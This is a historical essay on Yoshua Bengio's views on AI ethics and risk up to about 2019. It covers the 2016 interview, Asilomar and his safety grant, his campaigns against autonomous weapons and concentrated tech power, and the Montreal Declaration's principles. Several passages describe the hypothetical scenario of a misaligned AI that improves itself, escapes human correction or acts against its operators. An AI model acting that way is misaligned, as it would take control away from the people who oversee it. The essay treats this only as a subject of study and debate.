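# Yoshua Bengio on AI ethics and AI risk before 2023, and the Montreal Declaration

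## Bengio, deep learning and the fear of AI takeover, up to 2017

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the Université de Montréal. He earned his doctorate at McGill University in 1991, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and AT&T Bell Labs, then settled in Montreal, where he founded the AI research institute Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Since 2023 he has warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Much of the coverage of him now leads with that warning, as in The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

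Machine learning gives a computer knowledge through examples instead of hand-written rules. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. In a network for images, the first layer takes in pixels, and later layers respond to edges, then corners, then whole objects. During training, a method called backpropagation sends the error in the final answer back through the layers and adjusts each of them. Researchers had the method in the 1980s but could not train deep networks well until about 2006. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, Bengio listed the breakthroughs that followed: speech recognition around 2010, computer vision around 2012, machine translation in 2014 and 2015, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. He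 said he had expected none of them.

Worries about AI fall into two groups. Near-term harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, manipulation, job loss and misuse in war, come from AI that exists or soon will. Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes humanity to die out or permanently lose its future. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post of May 2015, traced the second worry to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage, and to his colleague I. J. Good, who expanded on the idea in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If such a system's objective differed from what people want (value misalignment), they might no longer be able to correct or stop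 it (loss of control).

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought this scenario to a wide public. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in a tweet that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning in December. In late January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he agreed with Musk and could not understand "why some people are not concerned".

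### The open letter and the press, 2015

Bengio played down the abilities of AI before the alarm began. In 2012, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he said a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added, "But ask me again in 10 years." The magazine told this story twelve years later, in a profile written when he was already famous for his warnings, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than a quotation from the time would be.

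In January 2015 Bengio signed an open letter on the aims of AI research, released by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. AI Magazine later printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Bengio is thirteenth, directly after LeCun and Hinton, and Musk, Hawking and Bostrom are further down. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press.

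The letter he signed is mild. It describes steady progress in AI, raises the hope of ending disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or machines seizing power. By signing it, Bengio endorsed research on value misalignment but took no position on how likely or how near a takeover was. Many reporters nonetheless treated the letter as an alarm. Within days, Popular Science contributor malachiorion (2015) complained in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* that the press was misinterpreting the letter's purpose.

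At the end of the month, Popular Science erred in the other direction with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which collected answers that several machine learning specialists had given the writer for a forthcoming print story. Bengio had the most to say. The writer asked him whether AI research was inherently dangerous, whether superintelligence was inevitable, and what he made of Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons. On the last point, the writer reported, Bengio spoke about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". Yet the article closes with the claim that genuine AI researchers do not worry about superintelligence sneaking up on them, "now or in the future", which, for Bengio at least, goes further than the writer's own description of his answer.

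A remark by LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, also suggests, at second hand, that Bengio's position was about timing. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still wanted researchers to think about precautions, and added, "as Yoshua [Bengio] wrote, we have quite a bit of time". Slate Star Codex, which quoted the remark, argued that the two camps hardly disagreed about timing and that their quarrel was over when to start preparing. In a 2014 survey, AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and some of the most worried people, including Bostrom, expected it later than that. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observed that the argument had played out on blogs and in the popular press, where both sides "appeared in caricature".

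### The interview of January 2016

Bengio's fullest statement of his view in these years appeared in MIT Technology Review on 29 January 2016. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him about the fears of Musk and others one at a time. The magazine wrote in a subheading that people who expect dangerously intelligent machines are "misunderstanding the state of computer science". Those words appear in none of Bengio's answers, but they are easy to mistake for his because his name is just below them.

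Bengio told Knight that some people were "grossly overestimating" the pace of progress. Results that looked magical came from many years of small advances, he said, including mundane ones such as more data and more computing power. He thought the work was useful but that people underestimated how much science remained to be done. When Knight brought up Musk's phrase about unleashing a demon, Bengio answered that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He said journalists liked the tale of a lone inventor in a garage, and companies liked to announce that AI was almost here and that they would deliver it. The field's past gave him reason for caution. In *Machines Who Learn*, a magazine article of the same year, he recalled the hope of the 1960s that scientists would soon replicate the human brain in hardware and software.

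Knight then asked about the central idea in Bostrom's and Good's scenario, that an AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied. He described machine learning as a "painstaking, slow process" of acquiring information through millions of examples. A machine did improve itself this way, he said, but very slowly and only within a narrow speciality. His algorithms did not rewrite themselves, unlike "little virus things that are self-programming".

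Bengio also considered the reliance on examples the field's largest unsolved problem. People had to tell the computer what was in an image, sometimes pixel by pixel. For self-driving cars, workers marked the pedestrians and roads in huge numbers of pictures. Humans and animals do not learn like that. "We're missing something big," he said, and he looked for it in unsupervised learning, in which a system works out the structure of its data without labels. He saw language as the other great gap. A machine would understand a paragraph, he said, when it could answer any question about the text as reasonably as a person would. "We are still far from that," he said. He expected that researchers would have to combine deep learning with reasoning and logic, and learn more from neuroscience, to get there.

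Most of this described the systems of 2016, as Bengio signalled with phrases like "these days" and "right now". The claims about labels and language no longer hold. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. On his test of understanding, Bengio conceded in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that within a month or two of ChatGPT's release he had begun to see that the top systems had largely mastered language. His remark about self-programming also described the methods of the time, and he gave no reason why later methods could not differ.

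If, as Bengio argued, science advances through an accumulation of small steps, a lone inventor is unlikely to produce human-level AI overnight, in 2016 or at any other time. But small steps can still add up to human-level AI, and they can add up quickly. Knight had also asked about both self-improvement and loss of control, and Bengio answered only the first part. He did not explain in the interview why people could control a machine of human-level or superhuman ability once it existed. Within days, a reader of the forum LessWrong called Manfred noticed this omission, writing that the interview dealt thoroughly with imminent extinction but passed over extinction that is not imminent.

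Bengio joked that he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity", and he attributed part of the public fear to science fiction. But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences of AI, he answered, "Absolutely," and added, "We ought to be talking about these things." His greater worry "in a foreseeable future" was misuse. He named bad military uses, the manipulation of people through clever advertising, and the loss of many jobs, and he wanted society to find a collective response instead of leaving matters to "the law of the jungle". He ranked these near-term harms above a takeover because they were closer, and he left open what might follow later.

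LessWrong readers, many of whom took existential risk seriously, disagreed about how to interpret the interview. V_V (2016) posted extracts there the next day in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* and counted Bengio among the researchers who publicly doubted that human-extinction-level AI was imminent. Other readers objected to the grouping. One pointed out that Bengio and LeCun thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people working on its long-term safety. Another warned that "rounding their comments down to a specific agenda" was likely to cause misunderstanding.

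The most informative reply came from David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, in 2016 or early 2017. Krueger called the interview "significant progress" compared with the Popular Science article. He had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and said of him, "he has moved on this issue". Krueger knew Bengio's private views better than any journalist did, but he was also an advocate for AI safety and had reason to see the movement he hoped for. He did not spell out what Bengio now believed, so his comment shows the direction in which Bengio's views had moved but little about how far.

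### Asilomar and the safety grant, 2017

Firmer evidence of a shift comes from January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, economists and philosophers at Asilomar in California. Bengio's slides dated 6 January, *Creating Human-Level AI* (Bengio, 2017), open with a list of recent breakthroughs, from speech recognition to robotics. The programme (Future of Life Institute, 2017) lists him on a panel the next morning, in a session on whether, when and how human-level AI would come and how to make future systems do what people want.

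The meeting produced 23 statements known as the Asilomar AI Principles, which Bengio signed. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he explained that he did not agree with every wording but thought it important to send a message, because the media and decision-makers did not understand what AI researchers thought. The principle of value alignment holds that designers should assure that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values. Bengio said he totally agreed with it, except that "assured" was perhaps too strong. He argued that some human values are innate and that machine learning and philosophy might both be unable to recover them, so perfect alignment might be impossible. He would have preferred a promise to do one's best.

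Bengio objected that the principle promised more than anyone could deliver. His reasoning was closer to that of people who worried about value misalignment than to that of their critics, who might have called the principle premature or unnecessary.

When Conn suggested that Bengio had not thought about AI safety as much before the conference, he agreed. He had not really known the people who worked on it. The technical proposals of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had impressed him. But he felt that most speakers had discussed AI that does not do what its makers intended, and too few had discussed people who use AI unethically. A talk on autonomous weapons had alarmed him, and he campaigned on the subject in the following years. He was also concerned about inequality, because he thought a violent and unequal society was more likely to misuse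 AI.

In July, Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) announced a grant of $2.4 million over four years to Mila for technical research on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a field the foundation classes under global catastrophic risks. Of this, $1.6 million went to Bengio and his co-investigators in Montreal, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Bengio had told the foundation he could productively use $400,000 a year for AI safety research, and it gave him the full amount.

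The foundation made the grant for two main reasons. Many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through Bengio's laboratory, so safety work there could draw others into the field, and the foundation's staff had found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and their own. This is a funder's description of a grantee and is not evidence that Bengio expected a catastrophe. Some of the foundation's technical advisers had reservations about his research plan, but it accepted this as normal in a young field and left him free to change projects. The grant complicates his later recollection that he thought it good that some people studied AI safety while he carried on with his own research, because some of that study was due to take place in his own laboratory from 2017.

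In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion of the news, one acquaintance of Bengio's called it a "pretty large change of mind". The commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" when they spoke at a conference three years earlier, and said the Asilomar meeting seemed to have persuaded him. Another acquaintance gave some of the credit to Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at Mila. These are informal recollections, but they agree with Bengio's own "True".

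By the autumn, Bengio had become more open about timing. In a *Voices in AI* podcast transcript of 2 October, Reese (2017) asked whether people would eventually build a machine as versatile as a human or more so, and Bengio replied, "Certainly." He refused to name a date, comparing research to climbing in a mountain range, where the nearest peak hides whatever is behind it. He said human-level AI could arrive "in maybe ten years" if existing ideas, incremental work and enough computing power sufficed, but an unforeseen obstacle might delay researchers for a hundred. He also thought progress would very likely accelerate because the number of researchers was growing exponentially. He still described scientific progress as gradual, as in the 2016 interview, but now allowed for a faster outcome.

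Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI had previously seemed "decades or even centuries away". But in 2017 he had given ten years as one possibility, although he did not call it the likely one.

In the same conversation, he brought up a modest form of value misalignment. He told Reese that computers working in the world would sometimes have to trade off a task against the harm it might do, and so would need to know what is morally wrong and what is socially acceptable. He believed that researchers would manage to teach them this, but that it would take a while. The harm he discussed most was unemployment. He expected automation to spread faster than earlier industrial changes had, so that people would lose their jobs in their thirties, forties or fifties. He suggested a guaranteed minimum income as one possible remedy.

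### The quotation "I'm not concerned about these things"

The sentence that people most readily cite as proof of Bengio's early indifference dates from 2018, after the period covered here. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a wiki page of collected statements, quotes him as saying "I'm not concerned about" the warnings of Musk and Hawking, and cites page 39 of *Architects of Intelligence*. The words are actually on page 33; page 39 opens the interview with Stuart Russell. The book came out in November 2018, and Bengio mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which places his interview in that year.

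The wiki's compilers also inserted Ford's question in square brackets and cut the end of the answer, which contained Bengio's main reservation and his harshest phrase. In full, Bengio told Ford that it was fine for some people to study the question, but that such scenarios were unrealistic and incompatible with "how we build AI right now". He added, "Things may be different in a few decades, I have no idea". He then said that, as far as he was concerned, the scenarios were science fiction, and suggested that the fears might be distracting people from problems they could act on immediately, such as killer robots and biased data.

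Bengio spoke more dismissively of an AI takeover in 2018 than he had to Knight in 2016, even though by then he had signed the Asilomar principles and held a four-year grant for safety research. The date of the quotation therefore makes it harder to argue that he steadily came to take the risk more seriously.

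## Campaigning against autonomous weapons and concentrated power, 2017 to 2019

Bengio had already signed at least three public letters against killer robots by 2018, when he told Ford that fears of an AI takeover might be distracting people from these weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons, popularly called killer robots, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person decides when it fires. The Israeli Harpy drone comes closer. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019), a briefing for Canada's parliament, it circles over an area after launch and attacks enemy radars with no human intervention. Experts and governments still disagreed in 2019 about whether any fully autonomous weapon existed.

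### The letters and the pledge

Bengio signed AI researchers' 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, as the Future of Life Institute noted when it published the interview he gave after Asilomar. On 20 August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries appealed to the United Nations about these weapons. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, released their letter at a leading AI conference in Melbourne. According to the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), it was the first joint stance on the issue by companies in the field. Bengio signed as a founder of Element AI, a Montreal start-up that built AI systems for other organisations.

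The founders had timed the letter for the opening of UN expert talks on the weapons, but the talks did not open because several countries had not paid their UN dues, as Project Ploughshares' *Canadians among experts calling for UN action on killer robots* explained. Ploughshares is a Canadian disarmament group that was campaigning for a ban. The press release said the founders wanted a ban too, but the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* noted that the letter was more cautious. In it, the founders asked the UN "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

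Bengio's next letter was blunter, and he was one of its five authors. In the *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 2 November 2017, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) wrote to Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister. Ian Kerr was a law and ethics scholar at the University of Ottawa, and the other authors were Hinton, Precup and Rich Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta. They asked Canada to do two things:

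- announce its support for a ban at that month's UN talks in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons;
- commit to working with other states on a new international agreement.

Nineteen countries already backed a ban on autonomous weapons, and the signatories wanted Canada to be the twentieth. Their model was the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, which Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy had initiated in 1996. About 200 Canadian researchers and experts signed that November, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, and the total later passed 650. The government had just put $125 million into AI research, and Bengio addressed its ambitions in a comment to the press: "Leading in AI also means acting responsibly about it."

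In early 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology announced that it would build military systems with the defence unit of Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that had invested in Element AI. Bengio signed an open letter boycotting the institute anyway. His co-founder Jean-François Gagné wrote to Hanwha more discreetly, according to *Can This Startup Break Big Tech's Hold on A.I.?*, a Fortune profile of Element AI (Vara, 2018). The institute and Hanwha soon gave assurances that they would not develop autonomous weapons.

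That July, Bengio and Element AI joined a pledge by about 2,400 researchers from 36 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations. The signatories again called for a ban on autonomous weapons. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio among Canadians signing global pledge against AI weaponry* reported that they also vowed to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons.

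### The arguments over a ban

The letter to Trudeau relied mainly on what it called a clear moral line, that machines must not determine who lives and who dies. Kerr added that the line holds "no matter which side builds or uses them" and that a weapon's effectiveness cannot justify crossing it. The 2018 pledge also warned that a machine might take a life without anyone being culpable. On this view, even a weapon that never hit the wrong target would be unacceptable.

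The campaigners' other arguments were about consequences. Both 2017 letters warned that autonomous weapons would allow war on a greater scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". Researchers in 2015 had feared an arms race, because such weapons need no rare or costly raw materials and every significant military power could mass-produce them. By 2018 the signatories thought a single group acting alone could start the race, which the world lacked the tools to manage.

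Bengio said he signed in August 2017 because autonomous weapons offended his sense of ethics and would probably lead to a very dangerous escalation. He wanted the international community to handle them as it had handled biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. He also argued that they "would hurt the further development of AI's good applications". He did not explain how, but people who associate AI with killing could well turn against its other uses. In 2017, then, he still saw a ban as a way to help protect AI's progress.

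Opponents of a ban can answer that autonomous weapons might save lives. Machines do not attack out of revenge or fear, or miscalculate because they are tired. Shapiro quoted a 2018 submission in which the United States told the UN's expert group that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and "with less risk of collateral damage". A country that sends machines also puts fewer of its own soldiers at risk. If this is right, a ban would lead to civilian deaths that more precise weapons would have avoided.

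Kerr replied that efficacy does not settle the matter. Other critics doubted the forecast itself. A soldier who fires on the wrong people may notice and stop, whereas a faulty machine will probably repeat its mistake until someone destroys or reprograms it, and an enemy who finds the fault can exploit it. Shapiro described these dangers but acknowledged that autonomous weapons might still kill fewer people by accident on average. Because the consequences were uncertain, the case for a complete ban depended heavily on the moral line or on the fear of an arms race.

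A further objection is that a ban restrains only the countries that obey it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" because each government fears that its own restraint will help a less scrupulous enemy (Newswav, 2026, *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*). Bengio had answered an early version of the objection in a November 2018 interview with MIT Technology Review (Knight, 2018, *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*). He admitted that no treaty would stop everyone, but said a ban would make a rogue country feel guilty. He also distinguished offensive weapons that target people from defensive weapons that destroy drones, and said nothing prevented other countries from building the defensive kind.

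Guilt is a weak restraint on a government that believes its survival is at stake, so his answer depends mostly on its second half. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Shapiro quoted, held a view that partly contradicts that half. He thought that autonomy helps both sides but that fully autonomous weapons would seem to help the attacker more.

### The outcome by late 2026

Trudeau's government did not join the countries calling for a ban, which numbered 29 by October 2019. That December it appeared to change course, instructing its foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to "advance international efforts to ban" fully autonomous weapons. This was close to the researchers' first request, but Project Ploughshares and other groups had pressed for the same thing. Champagne's successor received the same instruction, but the next minister apparently did not, and Ploughshares' *No Canadian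 leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) concluded that Canada had never acted on it. In March 2022 Canada joined the United States and four other allies in proposing principles that appeared to be voluntary. It did not sign a rival proposal from 23 countries for limits and other regulations.

Canada has stayed close to that position. In a working paper for the weapons convention, the Government of Canada (2025) endorsed meaningful human control "where it is required" to uphold the laws of war, but did not ask for a treaty. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin (2026) described the country's stance as "studied ambiguity" because Canada has spoken in favour of a ban but avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules.

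In Geneva the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty that most of the others want. In November 2018 they agreed only to keep talking, with no clear objective, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries Including the US and Russia Hamper Discussions* (2018). Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported that they again did not agree to negotiate at the 2021 review conference. In 2023 they asked the expert group to draft the elements of a possible agreement. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition. The experts reached consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, but only by leaving undecided what kind of instrument would contain the elements.

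At the next review conference, in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, but failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributed the failure to Russia, while activists also blamed the United States.

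Nine years after the letter to Trudeau, there is still no ban or treaty. The campaigners have gained allies, though 19 countries supported a ban in 2017, while the more than 70 counted since are willing to negotiate on a text and don't necessarily support an outright ban. The weapons have also become more like the ones the campaigners described. Martin says that forces in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and the war with Iran have arguably already used systems with very little human supervision. Activists quoted by ABC News say that armed drones that can strike targets independently have been deployed in a few conflict zones, but not widely.

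### The argument about concentrated power

In September 2017, between the two weapons letters, Bengio spoke to an Axios reporter at an AI conference in Toronto. The resulting article, *Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech*, repeats the headline's claim in its opening sentence. Later in the article, the reporter describes asking Bengio whether the biggest technology companies should be broken up. He "harrumphed" and answered that governments should enforce antitrust law. The headline goes further than that answer, because antitrust enforcement can end in a fine or a blocked merger as well as a breakup.

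He worried because he thought AI "naturally lends itself to a winner take all". A company with more data and more customers, he argued, has an advantage that rivals find hard to overcome. Its research laboratories become the best and attract the best scientists, whose discoveries bring in revenue that buys more data, computing power and talent. "It sort of feeds itself," he told Vara the following year. He told Axios that concentrated wealth becomes concentrated power, which is "dangerous for democracy". He added that governments had become "so meek in front of companies".

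Bengio had already seen companies hire researchers away from universities. Google recruited Hinton in 2013 and Facebook hired LeCun, and when a colleague at another university asked about students looking for postdoctoral jobs, Bengio replied that he could not keep his own students until they graduated. He gave less support for the political part of his argument. Apart from his remark about meek governments, he did not explain to Axios how a company with the best AI would come to dominate a democracy.

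He applied the same reasoning to countries. When Knight asked him about an AI race between them in the November 2018 interview, he said, "I don't like it." He wanted scientists to think about how to make AI serve as many people as possible, as well as how to build smarter machines. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried* reproduces a long extract in which he calls for "more democracy in AI research" and says that too much power in a few hands is dangerous even in a democracy. He was "very firmly against" military uses of AI but did not want to prevent non-lethal ones. Asked whether experts should work with the military on defences, he said he did not completely trust military organisations because they tend to put duty before morality.

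Bengio gave an interview to the journal Nature in January 2019, which was published that April. According to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'*, he said that those in power could use AI "to keep that power, and to increase it". He was thinking of surveillance by authoritarian governments as well as killer drones, and he warned that AI could worsen racial and gender discrimination. He was most concerned about what was happening out of sight in military laboratories, security organisations, and companies that served governments or the police. He wanted governments or international bodies to regulate AI, and said, "Self-regulation is not going to work." The week the interview appeared, he and more than two dozen other researchers called on Amazon to stop selling its facial-recognition software to police departments.

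The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots.'* (2019) begins with Bengio's fear that autonomous weapons could get "into the wrong hands". The danger he described came from the people who controlled the machines, though after 2023 the headline is easy to misread as a warning about machines that turn on their makers. Vara noticed in 2018 that he was impatient with worries about AI outsmarting humans, which fits the dismissive answer he gave Ford that year. The Montreal Declaration covers both of his causes, autonomous weapons and concentrated power, with rules on killing and monopolies. Later in 2019, he also connected concentrated power with value misalignment.

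### IBM and Element AI

Bengio criticised the technology giants while he worked with some of them. Axios reported that he was a consultant to IBM, as Hinton was to Google and LeCun to Facebook. Vara found that large technology companies paid for most of his university laboratory. He had also co-founded a company, Element AI, in October 2016.

He and Gagné intended the company as a remedy. It would pay university researchers to work for it a few hours a month, so that they could keep their academic posts. It would also build AI for start-ups and other organisations that could not afford their own, to help small firms compete with large ones. The founders vowed never to build AI for offensive military purposes.

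By the summer of 2018, Element AI had changed its plan and was pursuing the 2,000 largest companies in the world, because its systems needed large data sets that small organisations did not have. Gagné said the company expected to sell to smaller customers once the technology improved. Vara observed that, in the meantime, it seemed more likely to enrich powerful companies than to spread the benefits of AI. Bengio's own theory predicts this result, because if data is the source of the advantage, even a company founded to spread AI more widely has to work with the companies that already have the data.

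Bengio told Vara that he wanted Element AI "to become as large as one of these giants". When she asked whether that would perpetuate the concentration he complained of, he replied that the aim was to change the way business is done, "to make it more democratic". He named nothing in the company's structure that would hold it to that aim once it was large. Pedro Domingos, an AI professor at the University of Washington, called him "a little naive" for believing that his could be the ethical AI company. Bengio rejected the description and said that scientists have a responsibility to engage with civil society and governments.

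Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and friend of Bengio's, objected that although he signed letters against weapons and wanted to stay independent, he was supplying the world with a mostly white or Asian group of men to create AI. Of 100 students on his laboratory's website, seven were women. Bengio said the site was out of date but that he was "ashamed" of the situation, and that he was widening recruitment and reserving money for students from underrepresented groups.

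The compromises at Element AI weaken his claim that a better company could counter the giants, but not his case for government action. He did not expect business to solve the problem alone, and he told Vara that governments should regulate AI more aggressively, distribute wealth more equally, and spend more on education and the social safety net.

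## The Montreal Declaration: how it was made, what it says and what followed

The forum that produced the first draft of the Montreal Declaration opened on 2 November 2017, the same date as the letter to Trudeau about autonomous weapons. Bengio worked on both texts. The letter contained two requests to the Canadian government, while the Declaration sets out ethical principles for anyone who builds, uses or regulates AI.

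### Drafting and consultation

Université de Montréal organised the two-day forum with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder. At the end, the organisers presented a draft based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher, and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, directed the project together. In *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018), they explained that the drafters had deliberately kept the draft simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete it.

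The organisers then held 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested parties, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Dilhac and Abrassart also gave the period as February to October 2018, which probably includes further events that autumn. Each workshop opened with an introduction to AI and its ethics. Groups of five to eight people then discussed a scenario set in 2025 and proposed ways to deal with the problems they found. In one scenario, an elderly woman called Soline lives at home with a robot that prepares her pills, talks with her and monitors her dementia, while her family can check every interaction. Participants wondered whether she would want her family to know everything about her, and whether her relatives and doctors would still be responsible for her care.

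The discussions changed the draft. Participants raised both discrimination and the unequal sharing of AI's benefits, so justice became two principles, diversity and equity. The final text also adds principles of prudence, solidarity and sustainability. Knowledge no longer has its own principle, but a clause on autonomy covers digital literacy.

The scenarios were set only seven years ahead and covered education, health, smart cities, justice and work, so participants had little reason to bring up human-level AI. Dilhac and Abrassart treated an AI takeover as a popular misconception. They wrote that most people still associated AI with menacing, conscious machines that plan to get rid of humans, although the AI people encountered was as ordinary as a shopping recommendation.

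### Bengio's share

Bengio was one of the nine people who wrote the first draft, and he sat on the project's steering committee. The final text credits 18 writers, including him, in alphabetical order, so the order does not show who contributed most. Dilhac led the committee that developed the Declaration, and Abrassart led the public consultation. *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018) gives the full account of the process and adds policy recommendations. Bengio did not co-write that report.

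He was, however, the project's best-known scientist and helped present it to the public. When the university released the Declaration on 4 December 2018, he said he felt "a great responsibility" to see that AI benefited as many people as possible. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) invited all citizens to sign.

A few days later, Bengio (2018) gave his reasons at greater length in *The Montréal Declaration*, an article The Conversation published under his name. Killer robots had concerned him "from the get-go". He also wanted a guaranteed income to address job losses, and he wanted governments to make companies use techniques that correct for biased data. He expected AI to transform medicine within ten years. He hoped the Declaration's principles would become a basis for new laws, because he thought questions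 about the abuse of technology were ultimately political. He wrote of his own part in the debate, "It is my duty. I have no choice." He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

Several of the declaration's clauses match causes Bengio had already taken up, but they did not necessarily come from him. Most workshop participants also wanted to prevent monopolies, and most wanted a human to make the final decision wherever fundamental interests were at stake.

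### The principles and the clauses closest to his concerns

The Montréal Declaration (2018) has ten principles, divided into 62 numbered clauses:

1. Well-being: AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
2. Respect for autonomy: AI should give people more control over their lives.
3. Protection of privacy and intimacy: AI and data-collecting systems must not intrude on private life.
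4. Solidarity: AI must be compatible with the bonds between people and between generations.
5. Democratic participation: people must be able to understand, debate and control AI.
6. Equity: AI must contribute to a just society.
7. Diversity inclusion: AI must not narrow people's choice of lifestyles and experiences.
8. Prudence: developers must anticipate harmful consequences and act to avoid them.
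9. Responsibility: AI must not lessen human responsibility for decisions.
10. Sustainable development: AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability.

Clause 9.3 contains the moral line from the letter to Trudeau: "The decision to kill must always be made by human beings." It does not call for a treaty, and it leaves open how specific the decision has to be. For example, an officer who launches a drone that later picks its own target has decided that someone may die, but not who. Under clause 9.5, it is "not reasonable" to blame the developers or users of a reliable system that causes harm when used as intended. Since clause 9.1 allows only humans to be held responsible, nobody would be responsible for some accidental deaths, which is close to what the signatories of the 2018 weapons pledge feared.

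Clause 6.2 is the most ambitious on concentrated power. It requires AI development to "help eliminate relationships of domination" based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. Clause 7.6 is narrower and requires a range of suppliers for every type of AI service, so that monopolies do not form and undermine individual freedoms. Neither clause addresses the advantage that data gives to the largest company, which is the cause in Bengio's winner-take-all argument. Clause 6.7 comes closer because it supports shared algorithms and open data to train them. Clause 7.3 is relevant to Gebru's complaint about Bengio's laboratory, as it requires research environments to reflect the diversity of society.

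### Extinction and loss of control

None of the ten principles deals with human extinction or with AI that escapes human control. The closest is clause 5.7, which says "We must at all times be able to verify" that AI systems are doing what people programmed them and use them to do. Such a check might reveal that a system had begun to act against its operators, but they would still need a way to stop it, and the Declaration does not require one. The check could also miss value misalignment, because a system can do exactly what its makers programmed and still pursue something people do not want.

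Clause 8.3 requires AI products to meet strict reliability and security standards before they go on the market, and to undergo tests that public authorities can inspect. This would catch some dangerous systems, but not those that cause harm during development or that a company keeps for its own use. Clause 9.2 reserves the final decision for a human in matters that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation, but only "where time and circumstance permit".

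The writers had a precedent for going further in the Asilomar principles, which Bengio had signed in 2017. One principle called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Dilhac and Abrassart named Asilomar as a forerunner of their project, but when they described Bengio's contribution there, they mentioned only his warning about irresponsible and malicious use.

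### May a laboratory publish a powerful algorithm?

The clauses on openness show how the Declaration handles unlikely disasters. Suppose a laboratory wants to publish an algorithm that designs medicines, but a malicious user could use it to design poisons. Clause 5.10 favours publication, because AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". Clause 8.1 calls for mechanisms to limit the harmful side of dual use. Clause 8.2 makes an exception to openness, under which restricting access is prudent when misuse "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence". The principles have no order of priority, and the introduction explains that each one limits the others, so the exception prevails over the general rule if the misuse is both dangerous and highly probable.

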